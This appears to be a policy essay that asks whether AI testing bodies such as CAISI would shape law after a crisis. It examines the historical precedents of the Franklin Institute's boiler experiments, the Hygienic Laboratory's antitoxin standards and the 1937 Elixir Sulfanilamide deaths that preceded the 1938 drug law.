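# Regulation after crises and the value of testing capacity built beforehand

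## The claim, and the questions to ask of each case

Governments often pass safety laws soon after a disaster. In 1938, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before they were sold, a year after a toxic medicine had killed patients. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. It can open a policy window, a short period in which a legislature can pass a law that opponents had previously blocked.

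The window helps to explain when a law passes, but not what goes into it. Many people who work on AI policy claim that a body that already knows how to test the technology will decide, or at least strongly influence, what the government does while the window is open. Testing capacity means the staff, methods, equipment, access and records that a body needs to test a technology and judge the results. They argue that this capacity takes years to build and windows close quickly, so a government has to build it before the disaster.

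In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the fullest version of this argument for artificial intelligence. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now and to spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. An article in Lawfare (2026) similarly urged the US administration to hire technical talent before the next AI shock.

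In the United States the argument centres on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. People make the claim about CAISI because it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but no agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. Its skills are therefore most likely to matter in a future crisis.

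Charlie Bullock, one of the two essayists, told Transformer that if capabilities rise and something frightening happens or people get hurt, "there might be a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI."

The modest form of the claim is that testing capacity built before a crisis makes the law that follows better than it would otherwise have been. The ambitious form is that a body like CAISI is useful mainly because it is ready for an incident. One can value such a body and still reject the ambitious form. *On the US AI Safety Institute* defends CAISI, under its old name, for its everyday usefulness. It argues that the federal government should be able to judge whether the most capable models could help malicious people cause a catastrophe, that the institute already does this work, and that its role should stay nonregulatory.

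### How a window opens

The standard account of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The first is problems competing for officials' attention. The second is proposals, which specialists and advocates develop whether or not anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which covers the party balance, interest groups and what elected officials take to be the national mood. A window opens when the three can come together, and advocates then have a short time to attach their proposal to the problem.

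The timing matters most for the claim about capacity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist in advance, and that most windows close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement. Diplomats also prepare proposals in advance. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites US-led drafters who had an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, ready years before the politics allowed its adoption.

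Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, made Kingdon's loose notion of a focusing event precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He calls such an event "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get. Many disasters don't change policy, and *During Disaster* cites research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change unless earlier events have accumulated.

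The *Exxon Valdez* spill changed the politics around a proposal that was already before Congress. Congress had struggled for fourteen years to pass a comprehensive law on oil spill liability and compensation. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the 1990 act, names one obstacle that had seemed insurmountable, the question of whether federal law should override the states' own programmes. According to a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, Representative Walter Jones introduced the bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the tanker spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, concluded that public outrage over the highly visible damage ended the deadlock.

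The solution that was ready in March 1989, however, was a bill. Kingdon's theory doesn't require a laboratory, so the claim about testing capacity needs a further step. Courts can apply a rule about who pays for a spill with the skills they already have, but a law that orders tests needs people who know how to run them. If legislators favour proposals that look workable, a body already running the tests may make a testing law a practical option. This is plausible, but it goes beyond Kingdon's theory, and the historical cases have to support it.

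A proposal can also pass after a crisis because it is ready, even if it doesn't fit the problem the crisis exposed. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper (Birkland 2019), uses the USA Patriot Act as a warning example. Congress passed the act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many if not most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The lax airport screening that had let the hijackers through was only one of many matters that lawmakers took up after the attacks.

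A rival account gives preparation of any kind a smaller role. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a 2026 forum post, attributes strong safety laws to harm that the public has felt, such as smog in London, a burning river in Ohio, and children injured by the drug thalidomide. On that account, an AI incident that hit a hospital or an airport would produce regulation whether or not a testing body already existed. Both accounts can be true, since felt harm may determine whether a law passes while prior testing capacity determines what it may contain. They differ over laws that passed when no testing body existed.

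### Three ways for capacity to matter

Testing capacity could make a difference by finding or explaining the harm, by shaping the mandate, or by making the mandate possible to carry out. A mandate is a legal duty to test a product or submit it for review, backed by penalties or the power to block the product.

Finding or explaining the harm is the most urgent of these tasks, because somebody has to establish that the medicine or machine caused it, and how. A focusing event may not make its causes clear. Birkland's early work implied that it would, but he later called that view incomplete at best. He and Regina Lawrence found that explanations for the 1999 Columbine school shooting ranged from easy access to guns to video games and lax parenting. After the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the industry could argue that the event was a success because redundant safety systems had worked.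 Inquiries that start from nothing also tend to arrive late. The commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year afterwards and reported after Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. A laboratory with its methods in place might have an answer while legislators are still drafting laws. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, another forum post, makes a similar complaint about AI, that no technical capacity is ready to diagnose and contain the harm.

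A testing body can also detect a danger before any disaster. Its results are then what Kingdon called indicators, measurements that show a change in a problem. Indicators alone often fail to get officials to act, according to DeLeo and colleagues, so a body can identify a danger early and still have to wait for an event before officials respond.

Designing the mandate requires a different kind of knowledge. The drafters must decide which products to cover, which tests to require and what counts as failure, and people who have run such tests know which requirements are feasible. Winter and Bullock describe how a fixed definition can fail. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently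 cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass another statute to fix the threshold, so Winter and Bullock would let an expert agency write and update the definition.

Influence over design can also do harm, because a testing body may steer legislators towards the tests it knows how to run when the event called for something else, such as better security or clearer liability. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes a related worry: to a libertarian, building up the government's power to regulate means trusting officials not to invent problems to use it on. He replies that a surge of public demand for regulation may come anyway, and that companies would then prefer a government able to respond in a targeted way. This reply assumes that building the capacity does not affect the surge, which is hard to show.

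The third task, carrying out the mandate, begins after the law has passed. If nobody can perform the required tests, officials must either approve products untested or hold them back without good reason. Commenting on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that a mandatory evaluation would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Some of that capacity takes a long time to acquire, however much money is available. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a plan from the Federation of American Scientists for an enlarged CAISI, singles out highly secure computing as infrastructure with a long lead time.

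Yet carrying out a mandate is also the task that is easiest to do without capacity built beforehand. A legislature can pass a law soon after a crisis and give the agency two years to hire staff before its duties take effect. That delay matters little if the industry changes slowly, but it may matter a great deal with AI. An explanation of the harm is needed sooner, because it loses most of its influence once the law has passed.

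### Regulators and voluntary testing institutes

The best-known success stories concern regulators. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* takes the 1938 drug law as a precedent for AI, and by then the FDA was already enforcing an older, weaker statute. Depending on its statute, a regulator may have the legal power to inspect factories, demand records or seize goods. It may also conduct premarket review, which means examining products before they go on sale, with the power to keep them off the market.

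CAISI belongs to another class, the voluntary testing institute, which is a government body that tests products with the makers' consent and cannot compel testing or block products. It mainly does pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI model before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The developer chooses whether to take part and has a large say in how much the testers see. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) expected such arrangements to weaken as companies had more to lose by being open. They recommended making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise and drawing up, in advance, a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing proved inadequate.

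This difference affects each task. When investigating a harm, an institute has to ask for evidence that a regulator could demand. When a law is being drafted, a regulator can point to gaps it found while enforcing the old one, but an institute has no enforcement record. A new mandate extends what a regulator already does. An institute would have to become a different kind of body, because codification, the writing of an existing body or practice into statute, could secure its budget and duties without giving it any power over developers. The institute may have an advantage when a product does harm, because it has approved nothing and so has less to answer for.

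Citing the FDA as a precedent for CAISI therefore assumes that the FDA's effectiveness in crises came from its technical skill and that its legal powers were incidental. Where its effectiveness depended on those powers, the precedent supports creating an AI regulator and provides little support for a voluntary institute.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to steamboat boilers, medicines, oil wells and AI models.

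1. *What existed before the crisis?* The answer should cover staff, methods, equipment, access and records, and separately any legal powers. Dates matter, because an agency may have existed for decades and developed the relevant test only after the deaths.

2. *What did the body do in the crisis?* It may have identified the cause, traced the dangerous product or advised the legislature. Doctors, journalists, university chemists or the manufacturer may equally have done these things while the official testers looked on.

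3. *Which parts of the law trace back to it?* A law that follows a disaster and enlarges an agency proves little by itself. Better evidence would be a draft that the agency wrote beforehand, testimony that changed a clause, or a requirement that copies a test already in use. Some of the most important provisions may have come from a senator's older bill on another subject.

4. *What would probably have happened without it?* Other people might have supplied the same knowledge. In AI, part of the skill sits in independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers and could presumably advise a government at short notice. The nearest thing to a control is a country that suffered the same disaster and had no testing body.

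The last question is the hardest, and it is easy to answer a different one by mistake. Fourteen years of deadlock are good evidence that Congress would not have passed an oil spill law in 1990 without the *Exxon Valdez*, but they provide no evidence of what it would have passed after the spill if no bill had been ready.

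## Boiler tests and antitoxin tests by laboratories without powers

Two earlier American laboratories were in roughly the position CAISI is in now. They knew how to test a dangerous product but had no power to keep it out of use. The Franklin Institute, a private society in Philadelphia, studied exploding steamboat boilers in the 1830s with money from the US Treasury. The Hygienic Laboratory, a small federal laboratory for infectious disease, was working on diphtheria antitoxin by 1895. Congress regulated both products after people died. The steamboat law of 1838 made little use of the Institute's work, but the law of 1902 made the Hygienic Laboratory a regulator.

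### What the Franklin Institute tested

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst as the steamboat was leaving Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on how to prevent such accidents. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Ingham hired two investigators, but boat owners and officers refused to help them and said that explosions were none of the government's business. Meanwhile, the Institute had set up a committee. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to rely on questionnaires until Ingham read about it in a newspaper and offered funds. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and the Treasury paid for them with what became the first federal grant for scientific research.

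People who worked with steam disagreed about why boilers burst. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. Many western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The disagreement mattered for the law because, if explosions came from sudden, freakish forces, an inspector would learn rather little from testing a boiler's strength beforehand.

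Bache's committee tested these theories by experiment. It built a small glass boiler, fourteen inches long, with thermometers and a water gauge, and a larger iron one inside a brick furnace. When the experimenters injected water into hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. They also showed that water did not decompose into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler. They fed steam gradually into a boiler in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia until the boiler blew up, which showed that a slow rise in pressure was enough to cause an explosion. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes a summary of these refutations by the historian John Burke, whose 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" is the standard account.

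The committee also tested safety equipment. Engineers judged the water level with gauge cocks, taps set at different heights on the boiler. Burke reported, in a passage from his article quoted in an online discussion, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, that the cocks did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. French law required plugs of fusible alloy, a metal mixture that melts at a chosen temperature to warn of overheating. The committee found that steam pressure could squeeze some ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its behaviour, and Bache proposed enclosing it in a metal tube. A separate group under Walter Johnson built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron, copper and other boiler metals.

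The Institute sent its report on explosions to the House in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It also made recommendations to Congress, which according to Invention & Technology covered a system for inspecting and certifying boilers, minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and crews, and penalties for bad operation or noncompliance. The work was unusually complete compared with most policy research, and Congress had it two years before the disaster that finally produced a law.

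### The laws of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle*, a fast new steamboat, exploded just above Cincinnati. Estimates of the death toll range from 81 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*) to 151 (Langlois and colleagues), and the Senate's Commerce Committee counted 120. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in January at President Van Buren's urging, but the House had refused to act. After the explosion the House relented, and *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers became law on 7 July. Congress replaced most of the 1838 act's inspection system in the Steamboat Act of 1852.

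| Subject | The Institute's work | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Proposed inspection and certificates | Local judges appoint inspectors; owners pay them $5 a visit; boilers twice a year | Two inspectors in each listed district, under nine federal supervisors; boilers every year, with extra checks |
| Boiler strength | Showed that a slow rise in pressure can burst a boiler | No test and no pressure limit | Yearly water-pressure test; limit of 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler |
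| Metal | Measured the strength of boiler metals under heat | Nothing | Makers must stamp plates with their name and the iron's quality; minimum thickness |
| Safety devices | Proposed minimum standards; tested gauges and fusible alloys | Crews must open the safety valve at stops | Safety valves, steam and water gauges, fusible alloys, a reliable water supply |
| Engineers | Proposed qualifications | "Experienced and skilful", with no examination | Examination and a yearly licence |
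| Penalties | Proposed penalties for bad operation and noncompliance | Fines; up to ten years' hard labour for deaths through negligence | Fines, and prison for overloading a safety valve |

Historians say that the Institute's study influenced the 1838 act, which provided for inspections, certificates and penalties but had almost no technical content. Inspectors had to certify whether, in their opinion, a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but Congress gave them no method for finding out and did not say that an unfavourable opinion would keep a boat in port. An inspector's only income from the work was the $5 paid by the owner, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in March 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, taking the master's word that everything was in order.

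One of the act's few operating rules may have made boats less safe. It required crews to open the safety valve whenever they stopped, to keep the steam pressure down. But on most boats the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The Senate committee pointed out that an open valve then let the water boil away without being replaced, until it fell below the flues, the pipes that carried hot gas through the boiler. The exposed metal then overheated. A test on a working boiler would probably have revealed the problem.

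### Why the first law used so little

Many members of Congress did not want a law. Daniel Webster quoted one who said that the government should attend to its own business and let the people attend to theirs. Most opponents were Democrats who cited property rights, although two Democratic presidents, Jackson and Van Buren, supported legislation. Langlois and colleagues note that Democrats tended to prefer measures that applied after an accident, such as the clause that made an explosion itself evidence of the owner's negligence. Courts could apply such a clause without any knowledge of steam. In practice few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

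The chapter outline of Brockman's book on the 1838 law shows that the Senate's select committee was already working on a bill in December 1837. The *Moselle* disaster, like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, overcame resistance to an existing bill. Congress had little time to add technical rules between April and July. The Institute, a private society that had finished its project, had no standing role in the drafting, and Bache was in Europe studying schools. A separate law, approved on 28 June 1838, authorised tests of inventions to make boilers safer, so Congress was funding more experiments while it passed an inspection law that contained no test.

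The findings were also not widely known. The Institute's journal printed them, but the separate report ran to only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Even the Senate committee of 1840, which was well informed and wanted a stronger law, explained explosions partly by spray turning instantly into steam when it rose into overheated vapour. The Institute had tested and rejected a very similar explanation four years earlier. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a new report with long extracts from the Institute's study, and this time the government printed 10,000 copies.

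There was also nobody to carry out a better law. The committee believed that competent inspectors could be found in only a few places, and that the country was too large for a central board to supervise them. The Institute could run a boiler in Philadelphia, but it had no staff in St. Louis or New Orleans. This obstacle was real but perhaps smaller than it looked, since in 1852 Congress created nine supervising inspectors who had to meet at least once a year to agree on rules, much like the central board the committee had thought impossible.

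Ignorance can't explain the whole delay, because the same 1840 report called water pressure the only practicable way to test a boiler's strength and criticized the law for not requiring it. In 1848 the House's Commerce Committee proposed a bill on inspections, *A Bill Supplementary to an act, approved July seventh*. The law did not require a proper test until 1852, after the politics had shifted. By then, western boat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and they and other businessmen supported licences for engineers. As a concession to the owners, the new act dropped the presumption that an explosion proved negligence.

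### Did the laws save lives?

Langlois and colleagues compiled yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers, and estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. Multiplying the death rates by the distances gives the number of deaths.

| Years | Deaths a year from boiler explosions | Deaths per 100 million miles travelled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837 | 87 | 22 |
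| 1839–1843 | 63 | 8 |
| 1845–1852 | 149 | 10 |
| 1853–1860 | 72 | 3 |

There were 282 deaths in 1838, which the table omits. Deaths fell afterwards, but travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no effect of the 1838 act on explosions or deaths. They did find a marked effect from 1853. The earlier trend would have predicted more than four times as many explosions per mile in 1853 as occurred, and still about 1.7 times as many in 1860. They attribute the shift mainly to the compulsory pressure test.

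In that test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps it well above its working pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits, but without the violent release of steam that makes an explosion deadly. Congress set the test pressure for high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the working pressure.

These estimates rest on only eight years of data after the act, and other improvements arrived at about the same time, including a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was docked. Still, when the authors moved the assumed date of the break to 1848 or 1850, the break was no longer statistically significant, which makes the law a better explanation than general progress. This result also counts slightly against their suggestion that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. If the 10,000 copies of 1849 had changed practice quickly, a break should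 have appeared by 1850. These figures can't confirm the suggestion, but it may still be right, because the effect of knowledge that spread slowly would be hidden in the long downward trend.

The case for crediting the Institute with the pressure test is weak. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council had recommended that boilers be tested much as gun barrels were, and that each carry two safety valves, one of them locked. France already required both precautions. The Institute added a reason to trust the test by showing that ordinary pressure, rising slowly, was enough to burst a boiler.

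Its own speciality, the fusible alloy, fared less well. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the fusible-alloy clause of the 1852 act back to Bache's laboratory. Bache thought the common safety valve defective and wanted a device that responded to heat. With his guidance, the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed an alarm that went off when a piece of alloy melted, and by 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats. Engineers called it a nuisance and a humbug. By Bernhardt's account it apparently did not work well, yet the Treasury defended the alloy through the 1850s, commissioned chemists to improve it, and had an engineer prosecuted for interfering with the device. It was gone by the early 1860s. The testers' speciality had shaped the law, and the mistake took about ten years to correct.

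### The Hygienic Laboratory and the law of 1902

Diphtheria antitoxin was one of the first effective treatments for an infectious disease. To produce it, makers injected a horse with increasing doses of diphtheria material until its blood could neutralise the poison, then bled it and used the serum. The serum might be contaminated, or too weak to help the child who received it. By 1901, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, doctors routinely used antitoxin from local establishments that had no central or uniform controls.

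The Hygienic Laboratory belonged to the federal Marine Hospital Service, which later became the Public Health Service. It had made antitoxin, and an FDA account reproduces its 1895 logbook with the injection schedule for its horses. The exhibition *Safety for Millions* at the National Museum of American History used a notebook from the same year as evidence that the laboratory was already interested in a standard for the product. The laboratory therefore had staff, animals and working methods six years before the deaths, but it had no official standard of strength and no right to enter a manufacturer's stable.

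In the autumn of 1901, a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after being given antitoxin. According to FDA, city health officials traced the serum to a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim, which had produced more than 30 quarts of antitoxin. Jim had caught tetanus and been put down, but two officials had let some of his contaminated serum go out. Twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, nine children around Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination, deaths that FDA attributes to contaminated vaccine. Injecting some of the St. Louis serum into a guinea pig before release would probably have exposed the danger, but nobody was legally required to use this existing test.

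Congress passed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902. Historians usually credit the draft to the Medical Society of the District of Columbia, and the act's formal title mentions sales in the District before trade between states. The laboratory does not seem to have written it. Larger manufacturers had good reason to welcome federal licences, since one careless local producer could frighten parents away from every manufacturer's serum.

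The act made it illegal to sell vaccines, serums and similar products across state lines unless they came from a licensed establishment. Each package had to carry the maker's name, the licence number and an expiry date. Federal officers could inspect the premises, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. The act didn't specify any tests. It left the licensing rules to the heads of the Army, Navy and Marine Hospital medical services, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, and the Hygienic Laboratory did the technical work. According to NIH, this made the laboratory a regulatory agency four years before the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, which the Bureau of Chemistry enforced.

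Makers first had to show that their products were pure, and proof of potency came later, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Potency was harder to test. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich had defined a unit of antitoxin by its ability to protect guinea pigs against a fixed quantity of toxin. But toxin becomes less poisonous in storage while still binding antitoxin, so two laboratories using different batches could get different results for the same serum. Ehrlich therefore kept a stable dried antitoxin as the reference and measured each new batch of toxin against it. Milton Rosenau, the Hygienic Laboratory's director, prepared an American reference serum on the same principle, and in 1905 it became the official standard that manufacturers had to measure their products against. A standard for tetanus antitoxin followed a few years later.

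The potency standard was in force three years after the act and about ten years after the laboratory began work on the subject. That early work gave the laboratory a start, but it completed the standard only once it had the job. Having a useful regulatory duty also helped to protect the laboratory's politically more vulnerable research. The laboratory's successor, the National Institutes of Health, kept the regulatory authority through the polio vaccine failure of 1955. FDA's *The History of Biologics Regulation* dates the transfer to the FDA to 1972.

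### What separated the two outcomes

The Institute was arguably the better prepared of the two before the crisis, so skill does not explain the difference. It had completed experiments, published results and proposed a law, while the Hygienic Laboratory had unfinished work on a standard. But the Laboratory was already part of the government and had permanent staff, so Congress could give it a task without creating anything new. The Institute could advise Congress, and when its project ended, no federal body existed to take over the equipment or the expertise.

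The difference between the products mattered at least as much. A government laboratory could obtain a bottle of antitoxin, test it in Washington, and learn something about a whole batch. Boilers had to be tested one at a time, on the boat, and again as they aged. The Senate committee estimated in 1840 that there were about 1,000 registered steamboats, spread over the coasts, lakes and western rivers. Even if the Institute had been a federal agency in 1838, it would have needed something like the inspection service that Congress set up in 1852.

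Neither laboratory was central to explaining the disaster in its field. St. Louis officials identified the horse. In Cincinnati, the scientist John Locke prepared a report after the *Moselle* exploded. Brockman discusses it among the responses to the Institute's studies, so the earlier experiments gave local investigators some results to use. This helped during the crisis, but less than people usually expect when they call for a testing body to be ready.

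The laws also show less of the laboratories' influence than one might expect. The 1838 law shows the Institute's influence in its general scheme but hardly at all in its details. The Institute's subjects appear throughout the 1852 law, from water gauges to the quality of iron, but many of the same clauses could also have come from French practice or the experience of working engineers. Alfred Guthrie, for instance, wrote to the senator in charge of the bill about a fatal explosion in April 1852, and he later became the first supervising inspector at Chicago. The 1902 act contains no laboratory test. It gave officials the power to license and to make rules, which let the Hygienic Laboratory put its methods into practice afterwards without having to persuade Congress of each one while the public was watching.

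Congress would probably have passed some law in 1838 even without the Institute, because the *Moselle* explosion and public fear had created enough support. White argues that steamboat regulation as a whole came more from fear of sudden death than from any change in American ideas about government. A law with a pressure test was also possible without the Institute, as France had shown. Britain had little legal restriction and recorded only 23 explosions in the figures before the Senate committee, against 103 in the United States, but the comparison is of limited use because British steamers used low-pressure boilers.

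The Hygienic Laboratory would have been harder to replace, mainly because of the work needed after the act passed. Congress could have had manufacturers licensed and inspected without it, but someone would still have had to maintain a reference serum and settle disputes about antitoxin strength. Few places in the country could do that in 1902. New York City's health department, which had made antitoxin since the 1890s, might have managed it, but it would have needed a federal mandate to impose its standard outside New York.

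## The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and the 1938 drug law

The Bureau of Chemistry, the US Department of Agriculture laboratory that later became the FDA, became a regulator in 1906, after the Hygienic Laboratory had done so. By 1937, when a new medicine killed more than 100 people, the agency had enforced a drug law for thirty years, and Congress had spent four years arguing over a replacement that the agency had largely written. The 1938 act is best known for requiring evidence that a new drug was safe before anyone could sell it. None of the main bills before the deaths had contained that requirement.

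### From laboratory to enforcement agency

Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, ran the Bureau in its early years. In one experiment he fed a dozen young volunteers meals with and without chemical preservatives. The design was flawed, as Hilts (2006) notes in *The FDA At Work*, but quite a few of the men fell ill at the higher doses. Wiley began to doubt that companies should be free to sell a chemical first and test it later. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act allowed this. It banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs, but the Bureau had to find them after they reached the market.

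Wiley expected offenders to change their ways once his chemists found violations by testing products, and he saw no need for federal inspectors. Congress created them anyway. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Junod, 2018), the first inspectors were sent out with mesh shopping bags for collecting samples, which they reportedly left under a park bench. They became very good at spotting violations and brought in samples faster than the chemists could develop methods to test them. By 1930, when the Bureau took the name Food and Drug Administration, its field force was arguably its greatest strength.

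Some of the country's ability to judge medicines lay outside the government. Since 1905, a council of the American Medical Association had examined claims about drugs and given a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective. Federal regulators often relied on its findings, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history of the FDA.

The 1906 law dealt mainly with labels. The fullest account of its replacement is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, a law professor who advised on the first draft. He explains that the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, if it met its own stated standard of strength and carried no false label. Claims about cures were also hard to challenge. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover them, and the amendment Congress passed the next year applied only to claims that were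 both false and fraudulent. Officials therefore had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. They failed to prove this in the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes, and its producer went free.

A maker could also avoid trouble by putting very little on the label. Hoge, a lawyer for the medicine manufacturers, wrote in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation from the Viewpoint of Those Industries* that "silence brought immunity."

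### Six gallons of elixir

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company, of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the FDA's magazine, reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and the law did not require it. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

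Massengill made 240 gallons and began shipping the elixir in September, eventually sending 633 shipments. Patients who took it stopped passing urine, suffered severe pain and convulsions, and died after one to three weeks. Many were children with sore throats. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the AMA. The AMA asked for samples and wired the company for the formula. The AMA's own laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the poison, and the AMA issued a warning through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York.

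An FDA inspector confirmed that eight children and one adult had died in Tulsa, and other inspectors went to Massengill's offices. The company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, without telling them it was deadly. The FDA insisted on a second message, which warned that the product might be dangerous to life. The agency then assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search.

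Inspectors worked from the company's shipping records down to individual bottles. At one establishment they went through 20,000 sales slips. They also had to find and question 200 travelling salesmen, one of whom gave up his information only after Texas authorities jailed him. Some prescriptions carried no address, and some doctors denied having prescribed the drug. A doctor in South Carolina claimed that none of his patients had died, but an inspector asked around town and heard about a dead mill worker. The inspector found the man's sister and went with her to the grave, where the family had left a bottle still containing some of the elixir.

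With help from state and local officials, the inspectors recovered 234 gallons and one pint. Patients had swallowed the rest, a little under six gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children, while Junod and Hilts give 107. Junod also cites an estimate that the whole batch could have killed more than 4,000 people.

The FDA had authority to do this only because of the product's name. An elixir, strictly speaking, contains alcohol, and Massengill's contained none, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal power to ensure its recovery, and many more people would probably have died. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, publicly complained that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest ever under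 the 1906 law. Its owner expressed regret but denied responsibility, saying there had been no error in manufacture.

The AMA's private laboratory identified the poison, and presumably would have done so even if the FDA had not existed. But the AMA could not have searched thousands of records in several states at once or pressed the company to send a stronger warning. The FDA's inspectors saved lives because they had long practice in tracing goods and questioning reluctant people, and because they happened to have a legal right to seize the bottles.

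### The bill before the deaths

Early in 1933 Campbell visited Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, to discuss pesticide residues on fruit. He also raised the other weaknesses of the 1906 law, and left with permission to draft a new one. President Roosevelt approved the project. The drafting group consisted mainly of FDA officials and the department's lawyers, with Cavers and two other outside advisers. Cavers says most of the suggestions came from the FDA, which knew from its cases where the old law failed.

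The group's members knew the drug trade best, but they did not propose examining drugs before sale, the reform that later made the law famous. They had a free hand to suggest improvements, but their instructions were to work within the existing system, in which the FDA acted after an offence and the Justice Department prosecuted. Licensing was already a familiar idea, because Congress had required it for vaccines and serums since 1902. Cavers thought that licensing drugs would have protected consumers much better if it had been feasible, but he judged it politically impracticable and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of a comprehensive system.

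Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of products that the old law could not regulate or could regulate only with difficulty. These included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, visitors could also read letters from diabetics thanking the maker of Banbar for saving their lives, next to the same patients' death certificates. The exhibition became known as the "American Chamber of Horrors" after a reporter who came with Eleanor Roosevelt called it that.

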